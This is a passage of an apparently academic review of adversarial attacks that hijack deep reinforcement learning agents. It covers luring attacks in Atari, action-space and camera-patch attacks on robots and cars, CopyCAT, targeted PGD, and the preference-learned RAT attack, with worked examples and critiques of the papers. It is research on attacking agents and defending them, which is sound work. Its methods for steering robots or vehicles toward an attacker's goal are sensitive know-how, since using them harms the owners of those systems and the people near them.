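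This test is easier for the attacker than a real attack would be, because every target was a state that some sequence of H actions had just reached. A real attacker might want a collision that is hard to cause. Lin and colleagues also give no success rate for an unattacked agent. After one or five steps, most of an Atari screen looks the same whatever the agent does, so the results for longer sequences are more informative.

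### Training an adversary on the attacker's reward

An attacker can also define the goal with a reward. This is more flexible than naming a state, because a reward can describe goals that have no end state as well as the goal of reaching a particular state. Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) used this approach in Pong in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*. Their attacker received a reward whenever the ball hit the central fifth of the opponent's line, whether or not the agent won the point.

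Tretschk and colleagues used an adversary network that takes the four most recent frames and outputs a change to every pixel. A layer after it shrinks the change if it exceeds the budget, and the altered frames then go to the victim's network. They treated the two networks as one long deep Q-network and trained it on the attacker's reward, but updated only the adversary's part. The training signal must pass back through the victim's network, so the attacker needs white-box access during training. After training, the attack takes one pass through the adversary per frame, with no search. SA-RL, which came three years later, does not need the victim's gradients.

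The limit here applies to the total size of the change (the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes) instead of the change to each pixel. The standard setting allowed a total of 2.82 over 28,224 pixels, which, if spread evenly, is about 0.017 per pixel, or four brightness steps in an 8-bit image. The changes were visible, but Tretschk and colleagues judged that they would not hinder a human player.

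Without an attack, all eight victims played Pong well, each scoring over 100 points in 40,000 frames. Each hit the centre about 100 times as a side effect of trying to win. Under attack, they hit the centre as often as agents trained from scratch to do so.

Tretschk and colleagues compared this with a step-by-step attack, which they adapted from an older method for tampering with an agent's training. A separate agent trained to hit the centre chooses an action for each frame, and the fast gradient sign method pushes the victim towards that action. Against five victims trained for 80 million frames, the step-by-step attack forced the chosen action in 86% to 95% of attempts and produced about as many centre hits as the trained adversary. The other three victims came from OpenAI and had trained for 200 million frames. Against these, the step-by-step attack forced the chosen action in only 49%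 to 61% of attempts and produced far fewer centre hits, while the trained adversary still worked.

Planning may not explain the whole difference, because the step-by-step attack used only a tenth of the trained adversary's budget. Its budget was smaller because larger single steps forced the chosen action less often. An iterative search with the full budget might have narrowed the gap.

Yamabe and colleagues classify this method as a luring attack. The label fits loosely, since the victim in Pong has to keep behaving in a particular way, which is closer to following a target policy than to reaching a target state.

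### One pattern for every observation

The attacks described so far compute a new change for every frame, so the attacker needs continuous control of the data channel. Ying, Qiaoben and colleagues considered this impractical for robots that navigate by camera. Their *Consistent Attack* (2022) instead adds one universal perturbation, the same pattern of pixel changes, to every image. An attacker could do this by sticking a patch on the camera.

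Reward UAP computes the pattern from the victim's reward, while Trajectory UAP uses only whether the agent reaches its goal, which an outsider can observe more easily. In Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, the attack significantly reduced the performance of existing navigation agents.

Yamabe and colleagues describe the method as guiding the victim to a target state, with white-box access to its policy. But a fall in performance only shows that the robot misses its own destination, which is much easier to cause than arrival at one the attacker chose. With one fixed pattern, the attacker can't correct the robot's course after a wrong turn, so the pattern has to produce suitable actions at every point along the way.

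In *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, Buddareddygari and colleagues (2022) place learned patterns on physical objects, rather than in the camera's data, so that a driving agent that sees them heads for a target state. Yamabe and colleagues note that this attack also requires white-box access. The patterns change the scene that the camera records, not how the car responds to steering or braking, although Yamabe and colleagues class the attack as a change to the environment's dynamics. The attacker does not need to break into the car's software, but the pattern works only while the camera can see it, and its appearance changes with distance and viewing angle.

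### Changing the motor commands

An attacker who can change the commands sent from the controller to the motors doesn't need to deceive the victim. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) trained an adversary that leaves the victim's observations correct but adds δ to each command a, so that the robot carries out a + δ.

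Lee and colleagues argue that this is harder than altering observations. If a push sends the robot off course, the victim sees the true position at the next step and steers back. The adversary must keep countering these corrections.

In the experiments, a simulated robot drives to a randomly placed goal, and the attacker wants it to drive to a different one. At each step, the adversary's reward is the reduction in the robot's distance to the attacker's goal, so moving from 2.0 to 1.9 units away earns 0.1. The adversary also loses 1 at each step the robot is at its owner's goal, and arriving at the attacker's goal earns 1. The attack is black-box because the attacker needs a working copy of the victim and its environment to train in, but not access to the victim's network.

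Lee and colleagues trained one version of the adversary that reads the victim's observations and commands, and another that reads only the commands. Both also receive the distance to the attacker's goal. The table gives the average number of goals the robot reached per 1,000-step episode. The two goals were at least 1 unit apart, and the simulator placed a new pair whenever the robot reached either one.

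| Robot | Adversary reads | Attacker's goals reached | Owner's goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point (simple robot) | observations and commands | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| Point (simple robot) | commands only | 11.3 | 0.5 |
| Car (two driven wheels) | observations and commands | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Car (two driven wheels) | commands only | 5.2 | 4.5 |

The adversary that saw only the commands did better on both robots than the one that also read the observations. Lee and colleagues suggest that the commands already contain enough information and that the extra readings act as noise during learning. An adversary can always ignore extra information, so the difference must come from training. The result rests on only five training runs per version. On the Car, two of the five commands-only adversaries learned a useful attack, compared with one of the five that also read the observations. The averages also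 vary widely between episodes.

Some victims resisted much better than others. Lee and colleagues trained 15 more Car victims and found that those that often gave the largest possible command in either direction, 1 or −1, were harder to redirect. One explanation, if the push has the same limits as the command, is that a push of −1 reverses a command of 0.3 but only cancels a command of 1. However, switching between extreme commands wears out real motors. It is also the opposite of what helps against altered observations, where the actions should change little when the readings change.

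Further training under attack helped some victims, but only if they had already learned the task. In a test on victims chosen for their vulnerability, with goals at least 0.5 units apart, this training reduced the number of the attacker's goals that victims reached from 10.8 to 6.0 per episode. It also reduced the number of their owners' goals that they reached without an attack, from 11.5 to 9.4.

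### Copying a whole policy

Choosing a goal for the victim doesn't specify how the victim reaches it. In *CopyCAT*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) instead aimed to make the victim act like another policy throughout the episode. The attacker can write this policy by hand or train it on any task.

They also objected to two common assumptions. The first is that an attacker can run a new search for every frame, as in the attacks of Huang and Lin, which is generally too slow to do while the agent is acting. The second is that an attacker can alter all four frames that an Atari agent's network reads. Three of those frames come from the agent's own memory, so the attacker would have to be able to write to that memory. CopyCAT alters only the newest frame, before the agent receives it. The attacker may read the victim's network but not change anything inside it.

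The attacker prepares one mask δₐ for each action a. A mask is a fixed pattern of pixel changes that should make the victim take that action whatever is on the screen. From 10,000 recorded frames of the victim's play, the attacker computes the mask that maximises the average of

log π(a | newest frame + δₐ, earlier frames) − α‖δₐ‖₂

with every pixel change smaller than ε. The first term rewards masks that make action a likely. The second penalises large masks, and α sets the strength of the penalty. (The printed formula has a plus sign before α, but the description makes clear that the term should keep the mask small.)

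During the attack, the target policy picks an action based on the game, and the attacker adds the mask for that action to the newest frame. This needs no gradients or search, so it can run in real time.

It is harder to tell whether the victim has copied the target policy. The obvious measure, the share of steps on which the victim takes the target policy's action, can be high without any attack because two agents that play the same game well may often agree. A few wrong actions at critical moments can also change a whole game, so a high share does not guarantee similar overall behaviour, as Hussenot and colleagues warn.

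They therefore used the score as a second measure. The victim was an ordinary deep Q-network, and the target policy came from Rainbow, a later algorithm that scores higher on the games they chose. If the attack raises the victim's score to Rainbow's level, the victim has probably copied Rainbow's play. A rise in score is much better evidence of control than a fall, because an agent can fail in many ways but few kinds of behaviour score as well as Rainbow. The evidence is still indirect, since different styles of play can earn the same score. Hussenot and colleagues report that CopyCAT took control of trained agents on Atari games.

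CopyCAT is limited by its need for a separate mask for each action. An Atari game requires at most 18 masks. In the experiments of Yamabe and colleagues, however, each action of the simulated robot arms consists of four continuous numbers. Even if each number were reduced to ten levels, an attacker would have to compute 10,000 masks. Yamabe and colleagues consider the computation this requires the main obstacle to using CopyCAT with large or continuous sets of actions. They also mention an attack on self-driving cars by Boloor and colleagues (2020), which needs no masks but does not carry over to other tasks because its objective depends on detailed knowledge of the driving task.

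### Matching the target policy one step at a time

With continuous actions, an attacker who has both the victim's network and the target policy can search for a suitable observation at each step. Targeted projected gradient descent (PGD) looks for

ŝ = argmin d(π(· | ŝ), π_target(· | s)), over all ŝ in B(s)

The attack searches the altered states within the budget for the one where the victim's action is closest to the action the target policy would take in the true state. The function d measures the distance between the two actions.

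In the version that Yamabe and colleagues tested, d is the squared distance between the two movements of the robot arm. The search starts at the true state plus a small random change. Each of its 30 steps computes how each reading affects the distance, moves each reading by ε/30 (0.01 when ε = 0.3) in the direction that reduces the distance, and clips any reading that has left the budget. The attack needs white-box access but doesn't require training an adversary.

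Some reward-minimising attacks also use a target policy. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), alter observations to reduce the KL divergence between the victim's policy and a "deceptive" policy. They criticise earlier targeted attacks for assuming that the victim performs about as well under attack as it does normally. For example, an attack that forces the least preferred action relies on a deep Q-network's estimate of how bad that action is, but the estimate is valid only if the agent acts sensibly afterwards, which it does not do if the attack continues. A deceptive policy can take later steps into account, but the attack still searches for altered observations one step at a time.

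### When the target action is out of reach

An attacker who matches each of the victim's actions to the target policy as closely as possible can lead the victim into a state where they cannot force the next target action. In an invented example, a delivery robot reads one number from a sensor at each junction and turns left if the number is below 0.50 and right otherwise. The attacker wants the robot to reach the attacker's dock and can change each reading by at most 0.05. The target policy turns left at every junction.

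| Junction | True reading | Readings within budget | Turns the attacker can force | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.58 | left or right | B | C |
| B | 0.62 | 0.57 to 0.67 | right only | attacker's dock | owner's depot |
| C | 0.54 | 0.49 to 0.59 | left or right | attacker's dock | owner's depot |

Without an attack, the robot turns right at A and at C, and arrives at its owner's depot. A step-by-step attack changes the robot's reading at A to 0.49, so it turns left, as the target policy would, and comes to B. There, every reading the attack can produce within its budget is above 0.50, so the robot turns right and ends up at the depot anyway.

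Now suppose the attacker trains an adversary by reinforcement learning, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the dock. The adversary learns that B has value 0, because the robot never reaches the dock from there, and that C has value 1, because a reading of 0.49 makes the robot turn left. At A, a reading that leads to C therefore has value 0.9, and one that leads to B has value 0. The adversary shows the true reading at A, which sends the robot to C, and then shows 0.49, so the robot reaches the dock.

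In both attacks, the robot takes the target policy's action at one of the two junctions it visits, so 50% of its actions match. Only one of the attacks succeeds. If the attacker requires the route through B, no attack with this budget can succeed.

The luring attack of Lin and colleagues plans ahead, but it could fail here too. It plans as if the attacker could make the victim take any action. Both routes to the dock take two turns, so the planner rates them equally and may choose the one through B, where replanning would be too late. Tretschk and colleagues' adversary trains on the victim's actual responses, so it can learn to avoid B.

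On simulated robot arms, Yamabe and colleagues found that targeted PGD did worse than their own attack, which learns to plan ahead. At several states, the victim's action remained far from the target action even after PGD's search, as it does at junction B. Larger budgets, up to 10 standard deviations per reading, improved PGD's results on most tasks, but on some it still did not beat their own attack, which had a budget of only 0.3. They take this as strong evidence that step-by-step attacks are ineffective for this purpose.

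The test with larger budgets is weaker evidence than it seems. If a budget is large enough to produce every target action, exactly matching each one reproduces the target policy, and planning adds nothing. A failure at a budget of 10 therefore suggests either that no permitted input makes the victim's network produce the required action or that the search did not find such an input. The search was fairly crude. It always took 30 steps, so at a budget of 10 each step moved a reading by 0.33, which is more than the entire smaller budget. At any budget, a reading that moves one way for 10 steps and the other way for 20 ends only a third of the way to the limit. A more thorough search, with several starting points and step sizes, would show how much of PGD's disadvantage comes from its lack of planning.

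## Learning the target behaviour from preferences

CopyCAT and targeted PGD both need a target policy in advance, which an attacker may not have. Someone who wants a window-opening arm to close the window would recognise success, but might not know which motor commands produce it. Bai and colleagues designed RAT for this situation. The attacker compares short clips of behaviour, and a neural network learns a reward from the comparisons. Reinforcement learning on that reward produces a target policy, which they call the intention policy. Meanwhile, an adversary learns to make the victim act as the intention policy would.

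### Turning comparisons into a reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) trained agents without giving them a reward function. Instead, people with no special expertise compared pairs of clips of the agents' behaviour. Their feedback covered less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment, which was enough for the agents to learn Atari games and simulated robot walking. Some complex new behaviours took about an hour of a person's time to teach.

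In RAT, each clip is a segment of 50 consecutive states and actions. The label for a pair is (1, 0) if the first segment is better, (0, 1) if the second is, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. A network called the reward model, r̂(s, a), gives every state and action a number, and adding these up over a segment gives its predicted total, R. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two totals into a probability:

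P(first preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Suppose the arm pushes the window towards shut in the first segment and waves about in the second, and the reward model predicts totals of 3 and 2. The probability that the attacker prefers the first is e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.73. Training then compares this prediction with the label, (y₁, y₂), using the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −y₁ log P(first preferred) − y₂ log P(second preferred)

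If the attacker prefers the first segment, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over all labelled pairs. The gradient of each pair's loss with respect to R₁ − R₂ is proportional to the error in the predicted probability.

| Label | Loss | Pull on the difference between the totals |
|---|---|---|
| First segment preferred | 0.31 | 0.27 upwards |
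| Tie | 0.81 | 0.23 downwards |
| Second segment preferred | 1.31 | 0.73 downwards |

A single comparison doesn't show which of the 50 steps made a segment better, so the reward model has to infer this from many pairs. If segments in which the hand pushes the window are usually preferred, the model assigns higher rewards to the steps with the push, because the preferred segments have them in common.

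The comparisons also do not determine the reward's zero point. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every step changes the totals from 3 and 2 to 8 and 7 but leaves the probability at 0.73. This is harmless when all episodes have the same length, since every policy's total reward rises by the same amount.

Labelling takes human effort, so the attacker's choice of which pairs to compare matters. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) explains that Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. If three models predict that a person will prefer the first segment with probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a label will correct at least one of them substantially, whereas if all three predict 0.99, the label will probably change very little.

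### Training a policy on the learned reward

The reward model scores movements but does not produce any. To get a policy that does, Bai and colleagues use soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains two networks together. The critic, Q(s, a), estimates the discounted learned reward that follows if the arm takes action a in state s and then obeys the intention policy. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards

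r̂(s, a) + γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. If the learned reward for a step is 0.2, γ is 0.9 and the next state is worth 5, the critic's estimate should be 4.7. An estimate of 4.0 would therefore rise.

The other network is the intention policy, π_int. It learns to minimise the average of

μ log π_int(a | s) − Q(s, a)

over its own actions. The second part favours actions with high estimates. The first penalises a policy for becoming too certain, and μ sets how heavily. With two possible actions, "close" at an estimate of 2 and "open" at 1, and μ = 0.5, the best policy closes with probability 0.88. Lowering μ to 0.1 raises this above 0.9999.

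Some randomness keeps the arm trying alternatives during training. It also prevents the intention policy from giving any action zero probability, which could make the KL divergence infinite.

The reward model changes whenever new labels arrive, which would make the rewards of past steps misleading. RAT therefore uses the latest model to recalculate the rewards of steps stored in its replay buffer. Bai and colleagues took this procedure from PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a preference-learning method designed to reduce the number of labels needed.

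### One update of the adversary

The adversary is a network with adjustable weights α, and its output Δ gives the altered state ŝ = s + εΔ. RAT trains it to minimise

L(α) = average over stored states s of h(s) · D( (π∘ν_α)(· | s) ‖ π_int(· | s) )

Here π is the victim's policy, ν_α is the adversary, and D is the KL divergence between the perturbed policy and the intention policy. A separately learned weight, h(s), makes some states count more than others. The example below sets it to 1.

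In an example with invented numbers, the victim reads only the handle's position, whose true value is 0.40, and the budget is 0.05. Positive movements open the window and negative ones close it. The victim's average movement is 0.6 at the true reading and falls by 0.08 for each 0.01 added to the reading. Early in training, the intention policy's average movement in this state is 0.3. Both policies output bell curves with a spread of 0.2.

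The adversary currently outputs Δ = 0.2, so the victim reads 0.41 and its average movement is 0.52. The divergence is (0.52 − 0.30)² / (2 × 0.2²), or 0.61. The program works out how to change Δ by multiplying the rates of change along the path from Δ to the loss.

| Link in the chain | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| Loss, per unit of the victim's average movement | 5.5 |
| Victim's average movement, per unit of the altered reading | −8 |
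| Altered reading, per unit of Δ | 0.05 |
| Product: loss, per unit of Δ | −2.2 |

The product is negative, so a larger Δ lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, Δ rises by 0.22 to 0.42, the victim's average movement drops to 0.43, and the divergence falls to 0.22. In practice, the program adjusts the weights that produce Δ, so an update for one state also changes the adversary's output for other states.

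The middle link, −8, is a derivative of the victim's network. The victim's weights stay fixed, but the calculation has to pass through them, as it did in the Pong attack of Tretschk and colleagues. RAT therefore needs white-box access, which Yamabe and colleagues list among the limitations of existing behaviour-targeted attacks. As Bai and colleagues stress, RAT needs neither the victim's training reward nor a ready-made target, but the victim's network may be just as hard to obtain.

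An attacker without access to the victim's network could estimate the derivative by showing the victim slightly different readings and recording its actions. That takes at least one trial for each reading in each state, and many more if the victim's actions are partly random. SA-RL avoids the derivative by learning from the reward that follows each altered observation, but it has to run whole episodes. RAT's update needs only stored states, and each one yields a precise correction.

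A low divergence is only a proxy for control. If the two policies have the same average movement but the victim's curve is half as wide, the divergence is 0.32, even though the victim is doing what the attacker wants. The divergence can also be zero when the attack fails. If the reward model has learned to give high reward for holding the hand near the handle, whether or not the window moves, the intention policy will hover there, and a perfect adversary will make the victim hover too.

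### Why the target changes during training

RAT trains the intention policy and the adversary at the same time. The simplest plan would be to finish the intention policy, freeze it and then train the adversary to match it. Bai and colleagues argue that earlier attacks with predefined targets are rigid and that a well-designed target policy is hard to supply. This explains why they learn the target, but not why the adversary should start training before the target is ready.

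A better reason for overlapping the two is that the attacker can only compare what the arm has already done. At first the arm moves almost at random, so the attacker has to choose between two bad segments, one of which perhaps brings the hand a little nearer the handle. As the intention policy improves, the segments begin to include real attempts to close the window, and the labels can distinguish good attempts from clumsy ones. During joint training the victim also acts in some episodes, so the reward model and critic learn about states that the victim reaches under attack. An intention policy trained alone might never visit those states, so its actions there would be a poor guide.

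The drawback of training the adversary and the intention policy together is that the adversary spends part of its training matching a version of the intention policy that the attacker will later discard. In the example, the adversary learns to bring the victim's average movement close to 0.3, which still opens the window. If the intention policy later moves to −0.2, the adversary has to learn a different alteration. The published comparisons don't include a version that trains one after the other, so they don't show whether the benefits of training them together outweigh this drawback.

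### When the victim cannot follow

The intention policy controls the arm directly and can make any movement, so it may learn a behaviour that the attacker cannot make the victim perform within the budget.

The intention policy closes the window, with an average movement of −0.2. The largest alteration in the example, Δ = 1, raises the victim's reading to 0.45 and lowers its average movement only to 0.2, so the arm still tends to open the window, but more slowly. This happens even though the divergence falls by 75%, from 8 without an attack to 2. More labels would not help, because the reward model and the intention policy are already correct.

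If the victim also read a second number, with the same effect on its movement and the same budget, the adversary could shift the average by 0.8 instead of 0.4 and reach −0.2 exactly. Robots usually have many readings, which gives an adversary more options than this example suggests. But each reading may affect several joints, so an alteration that corrects one joint may disturb another.

Even when the victim can reach the attacker's goal, the intention policy may choose a route that the victim can't follow. If an attacker used RAT on the delivery robot from the earlier example, the intention policy might well go through junction B, because its critic evaluates B as if the intention policy itself would take the next turn. The KL objective would then push the victim towards B, where the attack fails.

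RAT shares this weakness with targeted PGD because the divergence scores each state separately. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning on the learned reward could, in principle, avoid B. Lemma 3.1 of *RAT* concerns such an adversary, which maximises the learned reward, but the training objective replaces that aim with state-by-state imitation. The two objectives have the same solution if the victim can match the intention policy in every state and the intention policy is optimal for the learned reward. Otherwise their solutions can differ, and the paper's convergence theorems don't rule this out, since training can converge to a poor match.

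### How many comparisons the attack needs

Bai and colleagues varied the number of labels on Drawer Open, a simulated robot-arm task from the Meta-World collection. The attack succeeded in 65.7% of trials with 3,000 labels and in 97.0% with 9,000. The paper reports this gain of 31 percentage points as 47.6%, which is the increase relative to the lower rate.

Nine thousand comparisons are a lot of work for one person, taking 12.5 hours assuming five seconds each. Three thousand would take a little over four hours. The 9,000 pairs contain 900,000 steps of behaviour, counting repeats, while the victims trained for a million steps. A determined attacker could still do the comparisons or pay others to do them.

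Thousands of labels are not unusual in this field. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), another survey, notes that the method of Christiano and colleagues needed about 5,500 for some Atari games. But an hour of human time was enough for some of their new behaviours, and that allows only 720 comparisons at five seconds each. The number of labels needed evidently varies a great deal with the behaviour, so the result for one drawer is a poor guide to how many another attack would need.

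### A script in place of a person

Bai and colleagues used a scripted teacher rather than a person to make those 9,000 comparisons. This short program "always provides accurate preference labels": it adds up the true reward for the attacker's task over each segment and picks the one with the larger total. Researchers who study preference learning commonly use such scripts because they are fast and let others repeat an experiment exactly. The rival attacks in the main comparison learned from the same number of labels, so the script doesn't give RAT an obvious advantage over them. But the label experiment shows how the attack improves with more correct labels, and a person would also supply some wrong ones.

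*RIME* (2024), a method for learning from noisy preferences, describes five kinds of scripted teacher, four of which are not perfectly accurate.

| Teacher | How it labels a pair |
|---|---|
| Oracle | prefers the segment with the larger true reward |
| Equal | declares a tie if the totals are close |
| Skip | gives no label if both totals are low |
| Myopic | gives more weight to the end of each segment |
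| Mistake | reverses the correct label with a fixed probability |

RAT's teacher is the oracle. The other types of teacher could matter a good deal to an attacker. Early in training, when almost every segment is bad, a person who skips pairs in which both segments are bad would give the reward model little to learn from, whereas the oracle still picks the slightly better segment. A myopic person would favour an arm that grips the handle in the last few steps over one that pushes the window most of the way and then lets go.

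Wrong labels do disproportionate damage. Suppose the reward model gives the better segment a 0.99 probability of being preferred. A correct label pulls the difference between the segments' total rewards up by 0.01, and a reversed label pulls it down by 0.99, so one mistake cancels 99 correct labels. If 10% of labels are wrong, the model's best prediction for a clear-cut pair is 0.9. It still ranks the two segments correctly, but the gap between their totals shrinks, and a network with limited data may also fit the individual errors. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark of irrational teachers, found that existing methods often performed poorly when teachers gave wrong labels. Researchers can use it to test an attack like RAT with imperfect scripted teachers.

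Real people can also be inconsistent in ways that these scripts don't imitate. Someone might prefer segment A to B for its speed, B to C for its smoothness, and C to A because C ends nearer the goal. The Bradley–Terry model gives each segment one total, so it can't represent this cycle. The best fit gives all three segments the same total and predicts a probability of 0.5 for every comparison, as if the person had no preferences. Two people labelling for the same attacker may also want slightly different things, and one person's standards may rise as the arm improves.

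Human labels are not necessarily worse than a script's, though. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) tested three methods with both. Two performed about as well with either kind of label, and the third did significantly worse with the script's. The paper concludes that the two kinds of label differ and should not be used interchangeably. According to the 2021 survey that counted the Atari labels, performance with human labels was mixed in the original work. RAT's success rate could therefore be lower or higher with people than with a script, and only a test with people would show which.

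Bai and colleagues claim that preferences align the intention policy with human intent "without the need for reward engineering". The learning program does succeed without direct access to the true reward. Its labels show only which member of each pair has the larger total reward, not by how much. But someone had to write the reward for each of the attacker's tasks before the script could label any pairs, and an attacker who had that reward could train the intention policy on it directly. The experiments therefore support the claim for the algorithm but don't test it for an attacker who has only their own judgement. The separate claim that RAT doesn't need the victim's training reward is unaffected, because the script uses the reward for the attacker's task.

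The project page for *RAT* plots the learned reward against the true reward on four drawer and faucet tasks. It describes the true reward as "derived from human feedback", but the paper's labels came from a script that read the true reward. A close match between the two is therefore to be expected. It shows that the reward model learned well but does not show that it captured what a person wanted.

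The claim matters most for behaviours that nobody has written a reward for. Bai and colleagues also attacked simulated runners and walkers controlled by Decision Transformers, networks that learn to choose actions from recorded episodes. They show pictures of one robot running backwards and another dancing on one leg. A script can score running backwards from the robot's velocity, but there is no obvious formula for scoring dancing. Someone must have compared the clips by eye or invented a score, and Bai and colleagues don't say which in the published paper or on the project page.

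## Choosing which states the attack learns from

RAT trains its adversary to imitate the intention policy in stored states. If a certain kind of state is never stored, the adversary gets no training on it, and its output there depends on what it learned from other states. An attack that collects its own training data can easily miss the states that matter most.

### Distribution drift

Suppose the attacker wants the window-opening arm to close windows, and that this requires the hand to reach the far side of the handle and push back. The victim never goes there on its own, and an untrained adversary disturbs its movements only a little, so the stored states contain only the hand opening the window or wobbling on the near side. The adversary learns what to show the victim in those states, but not on the far side, where the closing happens. To collect states from the far side, it would already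 have to be good at steering the arm there.

Bai and colleagues use the term "distribution drift" for this gap between the states the perturbed policy visits and the states that belong to the wanted behaviour. They blame it for the low success rates of SA-RL and PA-AD in their experiments.

The published paper doesn't measure the gap, and one of its results suggests another cause. On Window Close, a robot-arm task, SA-RL succeeded in 23.5% of trials with a reward learned from preferences and in 99% with the true reward. Drift alone can't explain the lower rate, since SA-RL trains on the perturbed policy's own states with either reward. But drift may have contributed through the reward model, which also learns from clips of the arm's past behaviour. A reward model trained on few examples of the wanted behaviour will probably score it badly.

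Other attacks choose their training states differently. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* first trains a deceptive policy directly in the environment, where the policy can find the routes to the lowest reward. *Toward Evaluating Robustness Of Reinforcement Learning With Adversarial Policy* (2023) describes an attack that can reward the adversary for covering more states. This should help an attacker who doesn't know where the victim is weak. But an attacker who wants one particular behaviour needs the states involved in that behaviour, and a coverage bonus may direct much of the training elsewhere.

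### Two ways to change the training data

RAT's first remedy is to have two policies share each training episode. The victim acts first, using altered observations. At a randomly chosen step, the intention policy takes over and controls the arm directly until the episode ends. Bai and colleagues call this pair the "combined behavior policy". A plainer name is "mixed rollouts", where a rollout is one run of a policy in the environment.

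Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps, the intention policy needs 30 steps to bring the hand to the far side of the handle, and the victim never gets it there early in training. If only the victim acts, none of the stored states show the hand on the far side. If the intention policy takes over after k steps, and k is below 70, the hand arrives at step k + 30 and stays there for the remaining 70 − k steps. Averaged over switching points from 0 to 99, about 25% of the stored states show the hand on the far side.

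The adversary needs to learn from states in both halves of the episode. A real attack begins with the victim in its usual starting position, so the adversary must know what to do in the states the victim reaches first. It needs the later states to learn how to keep the victim doing the wanted behaviour once it has started. The intention policy starts from wherever the victim left the arm, so its half also includes recoveries from awkward positions.

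Mixed rollouts require an attacker who can drive the arm directly during training. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real arm the attacker would have to control the motors, and someone who can do that has little need to deceive the victim.

The second remedy, the weighting function, changes how much each stored state counts. Suppose 950 of 1,000 stored states show the hand travelling and 50 show it pushing the window shut. With equal weights, the pushing states make up 5% of the average. With a weight of 0.5 for travelling and 2 for pushing, they make up 100 / 575, or 17%. The effect on the average is the same as if the program had stored the pushing states more often. But weighting cannot help if the program has stored no pushing states; in that case, only mixed rollouts can supply them.

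Bai and colleagues describe the weighting function as adjusting the occupancy measure of the replay buffer, which does not directly control where the victim goes. During a real attack, the victim, the environment and the trained adversary determine which states the victim visits. The intention policy and the weighting function are both absent at that point, so they influence those states only through what the adversary has learned. Yamabe and colleagues take a more direct approach with imitation learning, which trains the adversary to make the states and actions under attack match those in recordings.

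### How the program learns the weights

Choosing the weights by hand would be difficult, because a state with a large divergence may be an important one that the adversary has yet to learn, or one where no alteration within the budget works. Researchers who train image classifiers face a similar dilemma. As *Meta-Weight-Net* (Shu, Xie et al., 2019) describes, some give more weight to examples with a large loss, which helps when some classes are rare, while others give them less, because a large loss may mean that the label is wrong.

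Shu and colleagues let a small network learn the weights, using a second loss to judge them. RAT does much the same with two levels of optimisation. The inner level minimises the adversary's loss from the previous section, now written as

L(α; ω) = average over stored states of h_ω(s) · D_s(α)

where D_s is the divergence in state s and ω stands for the weighting function's adjustable numbers. The outer level chooses ω so that the resulting adversary has a low value of

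J(α) = average over stored states of [μ log (π∘ν_α)(a | s) − Q(s, a)]

with the action a drawn from the perturbed policy. This is the loss that trained the intention policy, with the same critic Q and the same μ, now applied to the victim under attack.

In principle, the program would have to train an adversary to completion for each candidate ω and compare the results, which would take far too long. RAT instead takes a single trial step with step size η:

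α̂(ω) = α − η ∇_α L(α; ω)

The trial adversary α̂ depends on the weights, so the chain rule gives the effect of each weight on the outer loss:

∇_ω J(α̂(ω)) = Σ_s f(s) ∇_ω h_ω(s), where f(s) = −η ∇J(α̂) · ∇D_s(α)

The formula leaves out a constant factor that comes from averaging over states. The dot product ∇J · ∇D_s is positive when lowering the divergence in state s would also lower the outer loss. f(s) is then negative, so gradient descent raises the state's weight. When the dot product is negative, gradient descent lowers the weight. Shu and colleagues derived the same rule for classifiers.

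In this example, an adversary has two adjustable numbers and two stored states, A and B, each with a weight of 0.5. For simplicity, each weight is a separate number that the program can adjust freely, and both step sizes are 0.1. The outer gradient, calculated over a larger batch of states, is (3, 1).

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the divergence | (4, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Dot product with the outer gradient | 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13 | 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5 |
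| f(s) | −1.3 | 0.5 |
| Weight before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight after | 0.63 | 0.45 |

With the old weights, the adversary's step is −0.1 × (1, 1), which lowers the outer loss by about 0.40. With the new weights, the step is −0.1 × (1.62, 1.08), which lowers it by about 0.59. In RAT, one network produces all the weights, so raising the weight of A also tends to raise the weights of similar states.

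The program repeats this calculation only periodically. In the example commands that Bai and colleagues published with their code, the interval between outer updates is 1,000 or 2,000, apparently counted in training steps. The adversary may change considerably between updates, so the weights can be out of date.

### How independent the outer loss is

Shu and colleagues evaluated their weights on a small set of examples with trustworthy labels, such as ten images per class. These examples contained information that the flawed training data lacked. RAT has no such set. Its outer loss uses the same replay buffer as its inner loss, along with a critic trained on that buffer.

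The two losses are also closely related. For a given critic, the policy that minimises the soft actor-critic loss gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/μ). If the intention policy has reached this optimum, substituting it into the outer loss gives

J(α) = μ × (average over stored states of D_s(α)) + constant

This is the inner loss with equal weights, apart from a scale factor and a constant.

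The two-action example from the previous section, with μ = 0.5, confirms the relation. If the victim closes the window with probability 0.5 instead of the best policy's 0.88, its divergence from that policy is 0.43. The outer loss is then 0.22 above its minimum, and this gap equals μ times the divergence (0.5 × 0.43).

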